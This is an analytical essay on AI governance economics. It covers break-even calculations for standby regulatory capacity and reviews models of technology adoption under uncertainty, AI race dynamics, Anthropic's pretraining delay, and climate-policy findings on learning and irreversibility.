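This example uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars. Building and maintaining standby capacity costs 3 in total, while a crash build would cost 4. A timely restriction would cost 200 and avert a loss of 500. If there is no danger, officials have a 3 percent chance of imposing a needless restriction, which would also cost 200, so the misuse term qW is 0.03 × 200 = 6.

The share s depends on how late the crash build finishes. Suppose the damage would arrive evenly over five years. If the capacity is ready two years after the damage begins, two-fifths of the damage has already occurred, and s is 0.4. If it is ready three months after, s is 0.05. If the warning comes early enough for the crash build to finish before the damage begins, s is 0.

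| Crash build is ready | s | Break-even probability | Break-even without misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years late | 0.4 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Three months late | 0.05 | 26% | 10% |
| On time | 0 | 90% | 75% |

The threshold in the top row is 9 divided by 210, or about 1 in 23. A government that expects to be two years late should build now if it thinks the chance that the danger is real is higher than that. If it could finish a crash build on time, it should almost always wait, because building early would save only the extra cost of rushing.

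The rows differ only in timing, so a government could agree with its critics about the size of the danger, the cost of the staff and the risk of misuse, and still reach the opposite conclusion because it expects less warning. At a 10 percent chance of danger, standby capacity breaks even at an s of 0.16. In the five-year case, that means a crash build a little under ten months late.

The construction budget matters much less than the risk of misuse. If building and upkeep cost 6 instead of 3, the break-even probability at s = 0.4 rises only from 4.3 to 5.7 percent. Misuse is harder to estimate and starts out as a larger cost. Raising the estimated chance of a needless restriction from 3 to 15 percent would raise the break-even probability to 14 percent.

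When the damage comes from a single event, such as an engineered pandemic, s is better read as the chance that the event happens before the crash build is finished, which could be close to 1. With these numbers, the assumption that a crash build is worthwhile fails once s passes about 0.59. A government that had waited would then do better to accept the loss than to pay for a late restriction, and the break-even stops falling and stays at 2.9 percent however much later the crash build would be. So building now is worth its cost even if the danger is unlikely, but not if it is extremely unlikely.

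A government may also confirm that AI is dangerous and still not restrict it. Suppose the chance that it would act is only 50 percent, whether or not it had built the capacity in advance. The benefit in the dangerous case is then half as large, and the break-even at s = 0.4 rises to 8.3 percent. Having the capacity ready could make the government more likely to act, but it also makes misuse easier.

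### When the warning is unreliable

Real warnings will sometimes be wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores misuse and assumes that the probability of danger is 10 percent and that the government has already built the capacity. A restriction costs 200 for certain and averts a loss of 500 only if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above R/B, or 40 percent. At 10 percent, restricting immediately would lose 150 on average. The capacity is worth having only if some future warning could raise the probability above 40 percent.

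Suppose warnings appear in 80 percent of the cases where the danger is real and in 10 percent of those where it is not. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 are dangerous, and 80 of those produce a warning. The other 900 produce 90 false alarms. A government that sees a warning is therefore in one of 170 futures, 80 of which are dangerous, so the probability of danger is 47 percent.

That is just enough to justify a restriction. Averaged over all the futures, restricting after a warning averts 40 and costs 34, so the capacity is worth 6. Building and upkeep cost 3, which leaves a gain of 3. With perfect news the capacity would have been worth 30, so even a warning system that most people would consider good loses four-fifths of the value.

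Now suppose false alarms occur in 20 percent of the safe futures. That makes 180 false alarms among 260 warnings, so only 31 percent of warnings are genuine. A government that weighs the costs will ignore every warning, so the capacity is worth nothing and the 3 spent on it is lost. The capacity is worth less than it cost once the false-alarm rate passes about 12 percent, and it is worth nothing once the rate reaches about 13 percent.

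The result of this example depends on the numbers chosen. If the initial probability of danger were 20 percent instead of 10, a warning from the poorer system would raise it to 50 percent, and the capacity would be worth 16. The capacity would also be worth more if restrictions cost less. If officials could restrict only the dangerous work, at a cost of 100 instead of 200, they would need only a 20 percent probability of danger to act. The poorer system's warning would then be good enough, and the capacity would be worth 14 even with an initial probability of 10 percent. Verification tools and expert staff could therefore be valuable because they would let a government target its restrictions, even if they saved no time.

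The comparison with a crash build also changes. After the better of the two warnings, a government that had waited and would be two years late could expect to avert 47 percent of 300, or about 141, but would have to pay 204 for the crash build and the restriction. It would therefore do nothing, so the whole 6 is a gain from having built early. A government that would be only three months late could use the warning almost as well without having prepared. Waiting would be worth about 3.3 to it, slightly more than the 3 it would gain from building now.

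The calculation already includes losses from false alarms, which are honest mistakes in this example, but not losses from deliberate misuse. The gain from building is only 3, so an expected loss of 3 from officials abusing the power would cancel it.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) criticizes regulators for putting off decisions until proof is complete, and recommends acting earlier on incomplete information, especially when a failure could spread quickly from one system to others. The example supports acting before proof is complete, since the government should act at 40 percent, and a danger that spreads fast increases B and so lowers the threshold further. But incomplete information can also be too poor to act on, and then a government that acts on every warning loses money on average. Whether to build therefore depends partly on forecasts of how much people will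 learn about AI, and how soon.

### Building now, waiting, or building only the slow parts

A government should build standby capacity now if a rushed build after a warning would come too late to prevent much of the damage, if it expects warnings good enough to act on, and if it can keep the risk of misuse low. All three conditions are necessary. A long build time doesn't justify building early if nobody would believe the warning, and neither does an excellent warning system if it gives years of notice.

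A government should wait to build standby capacity if a crash build would be ready in time or nearly so. It should also wait if the warnings are likely to be too unreliable to justify a restriction, though it might then do better to spend money on improving them. And it should wait if the people who would control the capacity are likely to abuse it. But where the main worry is misuse, waiting carries a risk that the formula leaves out, because a crash build puts the same powers into the same hands during an emergency, when there is less scrutiny.

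Governments can, however, build the capacity in parts, which take different amounts of time and carry different risks. Suppose the slow parts are trained inspectors and tested verification tools. They cost 2 of the total 3 but account for only 1 of the 6 in expected misuse, since inspectors without legal powers can do little harm. The fast part is a law that lets officials halt training runs, which costs 1 and accounts for the other 5. In an emergency, the legislature could pass it in three months, at a crash cost of 1.

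A government that builds only the slow parts would be three months late instead of two years. If the danger is real, this averts an extra 175 in harm and saves 3 in crash costs. It requires an outlay of 2 either way, plus a misuse cost of 1 if there is no danger, so it breaks even when the probability of danger is 3/179, or 1.7 percent. Passing the law in advance as well would avert another 25 and save another 1 if the danger is real, for a further outlay of 1 either way and a further misuse cost of 5 if there is no danger. This step breaks even at a probability of 6/31, or 19 percent.

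| Probability that the danger is real | Best plan in this example |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Wait |
| 1.7% to 19% | Build the inspectors and tools, leave the law until needed |
| Above 19% | Build everything now |

The package breaks even at 4.3 percent, so someone who judged it only as a whole would reject all of it at 3 percent, even though the inspectors and tools are worth their cost. At 10 percent they would accept all of it, even though the law does more expected harm than good until the danger is clearer.

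These numbers assume that the law is the fast part, which depends on how quickly legislatures can act. If passing a workable law took two years even in a crisis, the law would be one of the slow parts, and the case for passing it early would be far stronger despite the risk of misuse. Readiness also depends on the slowest part. Verification tools that are ready on time do not help much if nobody has been trained to operate them, so a government that builds some of the slow parts and neglects others may get very little for its money. Engineers' estimates of real build times matter more here than refinements to the formula.

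*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists early steps, most of which fit the middle row of the table. They include recruiting people to monitor AI, funding research on evaluations and on the trigger points at which measures should take effect, and running pilot verification projects that use satellite data or open-source intelligence. These steps are slow to produce results and hard to abuse. The paper also lists regulating the interactions of AI agents as their capabilities emerge, which would restrict what companies do and so needs a separate justification.

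IFP's preference for measures that would be useful anyway also makes sense in this calculation. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators who can test models themselves would cope better if the industry came to include many more developers or if progress became harder to predict, and they could audit companies more effectively even if neither happened. These benefits reduce the net cost of building. If the inspectors and tools were worth 3 for ordinary purposes, their break-even probability in the example would be zero, so a government could justify them without believing in the danger.

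Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, studied how much to build when protective spending cannot be recovered. Irreversibility favors starting smaller than the immediate benefits would suggest, since a government can add more later but cannot recover what it has spent. But if each addition has a fixed cost, it may be better to start larger. A government can start with a small team of inspectors and hire more a few at a time. It may be better to start larger with a secure facility whose equipment rival countries must both trust, because changing the design later could mean renegotiating the whole arrangement.

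## Formal models of regulating a risky technology while learning about it

The break-even calculation treats restriction as a single step that a government takes once it knows the facts. Several economists have instead studied how fast a government should let a technology spread while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. Their advice differs a good deal, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from. A slow start lets people learn before they are committed if information arrives with time, but it delays both the information and the benefits if people can learn only by using the technology.

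In most of these models, the regulator can impose a limit as soon as it decides to, at no cost, which in effect assumes that standby capacity already exists. The results can therefore show what a government would use that capacity for, but not whether it is worth building.

### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If so, a "disaster" strikes at a random date, and every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Sectors then try to switch back, but each has some chance of being unable to. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils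 were learning less.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people a little more confident that none will come. Their confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so the model is a pure case of learning by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

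A planner who cares only about average outcomes should let a sector switch when

gain from switching today > m × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

where m is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The least dangerous sectors go first. Because the expected loss is proportional to m, halving m roughly doubles the damage that the planner can tolerate. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

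In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. It would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 percent after 40. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

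When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows along with capability, so a fast-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Waiting also sacrifices less when growth is fast, because the benefits will be so much larger later that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more.

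The long timescale comes mostly from the assumed pace of learning. If a disaster took two years to appear on average instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 or 13 years. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. A government can correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology, or with a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date. In the model, the government can do either from the first day at no enforcement cost, and it needs to know only roughly how much damage each sector could do.

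Standby capacity could still affect the model through η. If inspectors and legal powers helped sectors abandon a harmful technology, cutting the chance of being stuck with it from 50 to 25 percent, and the other numbers stayed the same, the best date for full adoption would come about ten years sooner. A government that can help sectors reverse adoption can let them take more risk, so someone who wants AI to spread quickly also has a reason to want the capacity.

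### Learning that comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and reaches quite different advice. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b, so the planner would not use AI that it knew to be harmful. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of adoption, so the planner learns nothing without adopting AI and is certain to learn whether it is harmful only by adopting it fully.

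Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which research has a fixed chance of finding the harm regardless of how much people use AI. This is a two-period version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. He also distinguishes cases where the planner can undo adoption after bad news from cases where it cannot.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and a lab has a 50% chance of finding the harm. The last column gives the highest probability of harm at which the planner should immediately adopt fully.

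| How the planner learns | Can it undo adoption? | Adopt fully at once up to |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 25% |
| From use | Yes | 39% |
| From use | No | 15% |
| In a lab | Yes | 25% |
| In a lab | No | 19% |

With no learning, the planner compares the benefit of 1 with the average damage, and the two are equal at 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can undo adoption, adopting becomes an experiment that may be worth a loss. At 35 percent, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But it also has a 65 percent chance of learning that AI is safe and going on to earn 0.9, which is worth 0.585. The general threshold is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not match its own expression for the payoff.)

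Experimenting is more dangerous if the planner cannot undo adoption. Immediate full adoption is then best only if the probability that the technology is harmful is at most 15 percent. Above that, the planner adopts partially, at about half the full level when the probability is 25 percent, and adopts more only if no harm appears. Partial adoption remains worthwhile up to about 29 percent, so a mildly pessimistic planner runs a limited trial where it would otherwise have adopted nothing. Gans's formula puts this upper limit at 33 percent, but between 29 and 33 percent the trial loses money on average.

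Learning from use justifies faster adoption when the planner can reverse it. When adoption is irreversible, learning from use still justifies faster adoption if the planner is only slightly too pessimistic to adopt without it. If the planner would otherwise have adopted fully, it justifies slower adoption, unless the probability of harm is very low. Lab learning never justifies faster adoption, but it justifies delay when adoption is irreversible and the planner would otherwise have gone ahead.

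Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares to those of the internet. Early use may well reveal such harms in time to respond. It is a worse guide to dangers that appear only in much more capable AI systems, or to a single catastrophe in which the first clear sign is the loss itself. In Gans's model, bad news arrives at the end of the first period and the planner then stops the damage completely, which would not be possible with an engineered pandemic.

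The planner's power to undo adoption is also instant and free. But Gans works out the planner's payoff with and without this power, so the difference gives an upper limit on what it is worth. With the numbers above and a 10 percent chance of harm, the power adds 0.27 to the planner's expected payoff, or about a quarter of one period's benefits. At 25 percent it adds 0.51. At 50 percent it adds nothing, because the planner would not adopt AI in either case. Real capacity would be worth less, since no government could undo all adoption at once. By this measure, it is most valuable to a government that is unsure whether to allow a technology, and of no use to one already convinced that the technology should be forbidden.

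Gans also discusses spending in advance on the ability to limit harm, such as better cybersecurity or faster regulators, and calls it a form of insurance. When learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, this insurance weakens the case for adopting the technology quickly, because there is less to gain from discovering a harm early if it would do less damage.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

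*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale a technology in each period and can never scale it back. Information arrives both as the technology grows and as time passes, and scale and time can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after a technology has been widespread and in use for years.

The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does. The regulator doesn't know how large these gaps in knowledge and interests are. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case across all their possible sizes.

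The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets that path as a ceiling. The firm may scale more slowly. The ceiling changes with new evidence and can stay flat to halt further growth, but it never falls because the technology cannot shrink.

Their first theorem states that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the ceiling. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to control the technology directly, and the ceiling achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it might choose to go slower than the ceiling allows, and the proof shows that this can only help society. Suppose that success is worth 10 to society and 15 to the firm, while failure costs society 40 and the firm only 10. In a single period, the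 firm holds back only if it thinks failure is more than 60 percent likely, while society would want it to hold back above 20 percent. So whenever a warning stops the firm, society would want it to stop too. Over several periods the proof is harder, because the firm may also hold back to keep its options open, but society gains from that too.

The second theorem concerns *time-consistency*. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator still wants to follow it when the time comes. Many policies are not, because the regulator may learn enough about the firm to prefer a different policy, or may lose its reason to enforce the old one once the technology has grown. A firm that expects the regulator to change its mind may try to influence the next rule.

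Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case. Other policies can have the same worst-case guarantee, such as a cap combined with a charge that falls as the firm approaches the cap. But the regulator would later want to drop the charge, because the charge pushes the firm to grow up to the cap even when the firm has private reasons to stop.

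This removes one argument for writing strict rules in advance, because a government that would want to keep to a speed limit anyway does not need to bind itself in advance. But the theorem applies to one regulator whose aims stay the same. It does not cover an administration that inherits the limit and may weigh growth and danger quite differently from its predecessor.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. A dangerous technology can become safe at some rate, which is the same or slower once the technology has spread widely. Both theorems still hold, with a ceiling that accounts for this second benefit of waiting.

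A firm that exceeds the ceiling in this model faces an infinite penalty, which assumes that from the first period the regulator can measure how far the firm has gone and stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. The guarantee is also limited by the regulator's own information, since the ceiling is the path that an uninformed planner would choose. A government with more expert staff would set a better ceiling, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

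### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a small real example of both reasons for waiting. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. This use of the time fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's extension better than learning in the strict sense. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is unsatisfied with its progress by January.

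Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer over time. This is learning by waiting, because staff can study a finished model during those two weeks without using it to build the next one.

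The likely effect is modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, partly because other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the inadequacy of the 14 days almost beyond words.

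Anthropic could do this at once because it was restraining only itself, but outsiders have little way to check that restraint. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages of training anyway. A government that wanted to impose the same delay on every developer would need verification tools that could distinguish a deliberate delay from a shift the developer had already planned.

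### A race between rivals

Unlike the models above, which each have a single regulator in charge, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Under standard real options theory, great uncertainty should make both countries wait. Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead.

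Let V be the value of AGI to the country that gets it first, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss to each country from a global catastrophe, and π the chance that the AGI is safe. Longer safety research raises π. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower gets no prize but shares fully in the catastrophe. A country deciding whether to lead compares the two payoffs, which differ by πV − I because the catastrophe appears in both and cancels out.

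In another invented example, V is 100, D is 300, I is 1 and π is 60 percent. The leader expects to lose 61 and the follower 120, so each country would rather lead, although leading is worse than if nobody had deployed AGI. If D doubles to 600, the leader expects to lose 181 and the follower 240. The gap is still 59, so both countries race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which countries race even though leading is worse for them than no deployment. With D at 300, the region runs from a prize V of less than 2 to one of about 202.

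This is why Tan expects small disasters to change little. A "warning shot", such as an AI-driven financial crash or an attack on a power grid, might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. That would raise their estimate of D, which has no effect on the race. A warning could also lower their estimate of π, which would weaken the incentive to lead because a leader who expects to fail has less to gain. But in this example, π would have to fall below 1 percent before either country preferred to follow.

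Concern about safety can even make the race worse. If a country believes that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, leading becomes more attractive by a tenth of D, or 30, so a worse catastrophe increases the incentive to lead. Tan gives Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of people who reason this way. In his November essay, Amodei still argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

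The weak point is the follower's payoff, because Tan assumes that when one country holds back, the other deploys at that same moment with the same chance of failure. If holding back persuaded the rival to hold back too, both would gain time for safety research, π would rise, and the size of D would matter again. D therefore cancels out only if neither country can influence the other's timing. That may be a fair description of a race without verification, but it is less accurate when each side can see what the other is doing and expects it to respond.

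Anthropic's six-week delay does not really contradict Tan. Amodei puts American companies' lead over Chinese ones at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is a small part of that. A leader can safely stop for a while if it knows that its rival cannot catch up in that time.

Tan discusses several remedies. If both countries shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first and the race would end. A leader could also face its own penalty for a catastrophe, on top of its share of the global loss. When the winner takes everything, that penalty has to be as large as D to remove the suicide region. (Tan's printed formula implies that no penalty is needed in that case, which conflicts with the rest of his model.) Nobody could collect such a sum after a global catastrophe, so a government would have to demand it in advance, for example as a deposit.

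Reliable verification would let a country with a comfortable lead pause to work on safety. But near the end of the race it could make an unsafe deployment more likely, since a country that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system of its own.

The basic game has no regulator, so nobody can impose a limit. The remedies need a regulator that both countries obey, and Tan does not explain where it would come from or how long it would take to set up. His result also weakens the break-even calculation's assumption that a government restricts AI once it knows the danger is real, because in this race both governments know the danger and deploy anyway. Standby capacity that one country built for use at home would not help much, but capacity that let each side check on the other might.

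### What a regulator has to observe

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), deals more directly with what enforcement requires. Gan models a developer that divides its growing computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safe. A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to ensure that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator, this one has to commit to its rules before it knows how much protection safety research provides.

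Gan finds that the regulator can sometimes keep both promises by having the developer do safety research first and then follow its original development path. Because the available computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can do the same capability research with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

In his main scenario, no rule can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. This plan requires safety research to be about 21 percent more productive than that minimum. At that level, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent and costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years' services. If safety research is as productive as those judgments imply, the cheapest version of the plan starts with 7.5 months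 of safety research and costs customers 4.1 percent of that value.

Gan's rules take effect immediately too, but he lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|
| Stop all research and serve only customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Stop capability research and move its computing power to safety | That the research has stopped and that the freed computing power really goes to safety |
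| Use only older models for capability research | Which model the researchers are using |
| Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety | How the developer classifies its computing power, and what safety research it publishes |
| Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short version of the rule about older models. To enforce it, an inspector would have to see inside a company's research, because counting the chips in a data center would reveal little about that work. The ceiling on risk comes closest to what the public wants from regulation, but it is the hardest of these rules to enforce because nobody yet knows how to measure a monthly chance of catastrophe. A government that wanted to use the ceiling would have to start training assessors and developing methods well in advance.

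In this model too, a pause that begins late cannot make up for the risk people have already run. The period Gan studies starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. At that pace, a government that began two years of preparation at the start of the period would finish six months after it ended.

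## What climate-policy models found about learning and irreversibility

Since the early 1990s, climate economists have tested the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry in much more detail than economists who model AI regulation. Climate economists can start from measured emissions and decades of science, while those who model AI regulation have to guess most of their numbers.

Ha-Duong (1998) explains in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* that climate change is a harder case than damming a canyon. A dam destroys a valley and uses up money that can't be recovered, so both kinds of irreversibility are reasons to wait before building. With climate change they conflict. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but doing so means replacing machinery early at a cost that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait.

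### Why expecting to learn can justify less caution

Well before the climate debate, Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how the prospect of better information should affect a choice today. In the model, a person makes one choice, receives some news and then makes another. Epstein compared people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how informative their news will be.

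The effect of better information on today's choice depends on how the later value of one more unit of that choice varies with what the person comes to believe. Better information pushes beliefs toward the extremes. If a graph of that value against beliefs curves upward, its average over extreme beliefs is higher than its value at a middling belief, so the person should choose more today. If the graph curves downward, the person should choose less, and if it does some of each, better information can move today's choice either way.

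Epstein gives examples of both outcomes. A planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot restore it should pave less when better information is coming, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. A saver who will soon know more about investment returns might save more, to have money ready for a good opportunity, or might save less, because they expect to invest more wisely later and be more comfortable as a result.

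An invented climate example shows the same ambiguity. A country may need to cut its emissions by 100 million tons over two decades. Cutting x million tons in one decade costs x² million dollars, so rushing costs more. The climate has a 25 percent chance of being sensitive, in which case missing the target brings a fixed loss.

If the country will learn nothing new, the cheapest safe plan is to cut 50 in each decade, which costs $5 billion in total. If it will learn the truth after the first decade, it can cut 20 now and the other 80 only if necessary, which costs $2 billion on average. Either way, it can also do nothing and accept a one-in-four chance of the loss.

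| Loss if the target matters and the country misses it | Best cut this decade, no news coming | Best cut this decade, news coming |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $12 billion | 0 | 20 |
| $30 billion | 50 | 20 |

When the loss is $30 billion, expecting news makes the country cut less today, because it can put off most of the cuts until it knows whether they are necessary. Expecting news makes it cut more when the loss is $12 billion, because without news the full cut would not be worth its cost and the country would not start.

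Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether to cut emissions more or less. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model. For most parameter values, they found that a government should cut emissions less now if it expects to get better information about the damage later. Many climate-policy advisers had assumed the opposite.

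### Which attitudes to risk support precaution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, suggest why climate differs from the forest. The forest planner may learn that the land was precious and wish to undo the development. The climate equivalent would be wanting negative emissions, which they thought unlikely. Emissions do harm mainly by adding to the stock of greenhouse gases, which makes later emissions more dangerous. AI may be closer to the forest, since a government might well wish to recall a model's published weights.

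Gollier and colleagues model people who consume a good that may prove toxic, with damage proportional to the accumulated total. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before the second period. Better knowledge raises future consumption on average, so people worry less and consume more today. But it also makes future consumption more variable, because people will consume a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad. Cautious people respond to that variability by consuming less today.

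Caution is justified only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much extra people save when their future income becomes riskier. For the preferences economists most often assume, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. At 1, a 10 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and above 1 it is worth less to the rich person. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold. For less standard preferences, prudence of more than twice risk aversion guarantees caution only if the risk is small or has two possible outcomes.

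In one numerical example, high and low damage are equally likely at first, and news can shift the odds to 70–30. With risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of such news cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4 even if nothing is irreversible. If people cannot remove what has already built up, consumption falls below 2. With risk aversion of 2, more informative news raises today's consumption when nothing is irreversible. When the build-up is irreversible, slightly more informative news can lower or raise consumption, depending on how informative the news already was.

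When risk aversion is exactly 1, learning has no effect unless irreversibility matters. Many climate models of the 1990s used this value, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why they found that learning made little difference.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, is more favorable to the original argument, suggesting that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized. But it also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. In Epstein's savings example, those are the people with high risk aversion.

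### What the simulations found

Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes a 1992 model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent and a government learns about the damage between periods. In the model, faster learning is a reason to emit less at the start if none of the cost of cutting emissions is sunk, but it can be a reason to emit either more or less if part of the cost is sunk.

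Kolstad used numerical models of the climate and the economy. In a 1994 working paper, he found that sunk investment had a stronger effect than irreversible climate change, except for catastrophes. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (Kolstad, 1996) treats the damage from warming as uncertain and finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. The equivalent for AI would be a restriction that lapses unless officials renew it.

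Other simulations gave different results. According to Ha-Duong, William Nordhaus found that allowing for uncertainty raised the best rate of emission cuts by about 50 percent. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found that the best policy for the next 20 to 40 years was roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved.

Ha-Duong's study measured quasi-option value directly. In its model, the world chooses between cutting emissions early and staying close to business as usual until 2020, then chooses whether to hold carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. In the central case, there is a 10 percent chance that climate damage will be 7.8 times as high as otherwise. Ha-Duong solved the model once with the world learning how high the damage will be before its 2020 choice and once without.

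In the central case, early cuts cost 0.51 percent of 1990 world output more than delay if no news is coming, but only 0.26 percent more if news is coming. The difference of 0.25 percent, about $50 billion, is the option value of early cuts. Delay makes the 450 target more expensive to reach, so news that the target is necessary is less useful after a delay.

Ha-Duong also varied how many years the economy needs to adjust to lower emissions. The figures are percentages of 1990 world output, and a negative cost means that early cuts are cheaper than delay.

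| Adjustment time | Extra cost of early cuts, no news | Extra cost of early cuts, with news | Option value of early cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 50 years | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 200 years | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

In each row, news roughly halves the gap between the two policies, whichever is cheaper, because a poor choice now does less harm if it can be corrected later. Option value was positive in six of the ten cases Ha-Duong tried and negative in four, and it never changed which policy was best. He points out that the best policy stayed the same partly because the model offers only two. If governments could choose any amount of early abatement, the news might well change how much they chose.

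An economy's adjustment time resembles the build time of standby capacity. Longer adjustment times raise option value but weaken the overall case for early emissions cuts, probably because a slow-moving economy also makes early cuts expensive. Longer build times would weaken the case for standby capacity in the same way only if preparing to restrict AI cost as much as restricting it.

The probability of severe damage affected the case for early cuts far more than learning did. When learning was expected, early cuts cost 1.52 percent of world output more than delay if that probability was 2 percent, and 6.05 percent less if it was 50 percent. Without learning, they would have cost 10.9 percent less at the 50 percent probability, so at high probabilities learning weakened an already strong case for early cuts.

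Pindyck (2000) studies when to act rather than how much to do. In his model, a government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to end a source of pollution for good. The annual damage from each ton of the pollutant varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 percent a year. Two percent of the pollutant disappears each year, and the discount rate is 4 percent.

If the damage were certain to stay constant, the government should act once it reached $16 per ton. Because future damage is uncertain, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. If the damage is $20 today, acting now would gain about $0.5 billion on average, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the standard deviation were 40 percent, the threshold would be almost $60.

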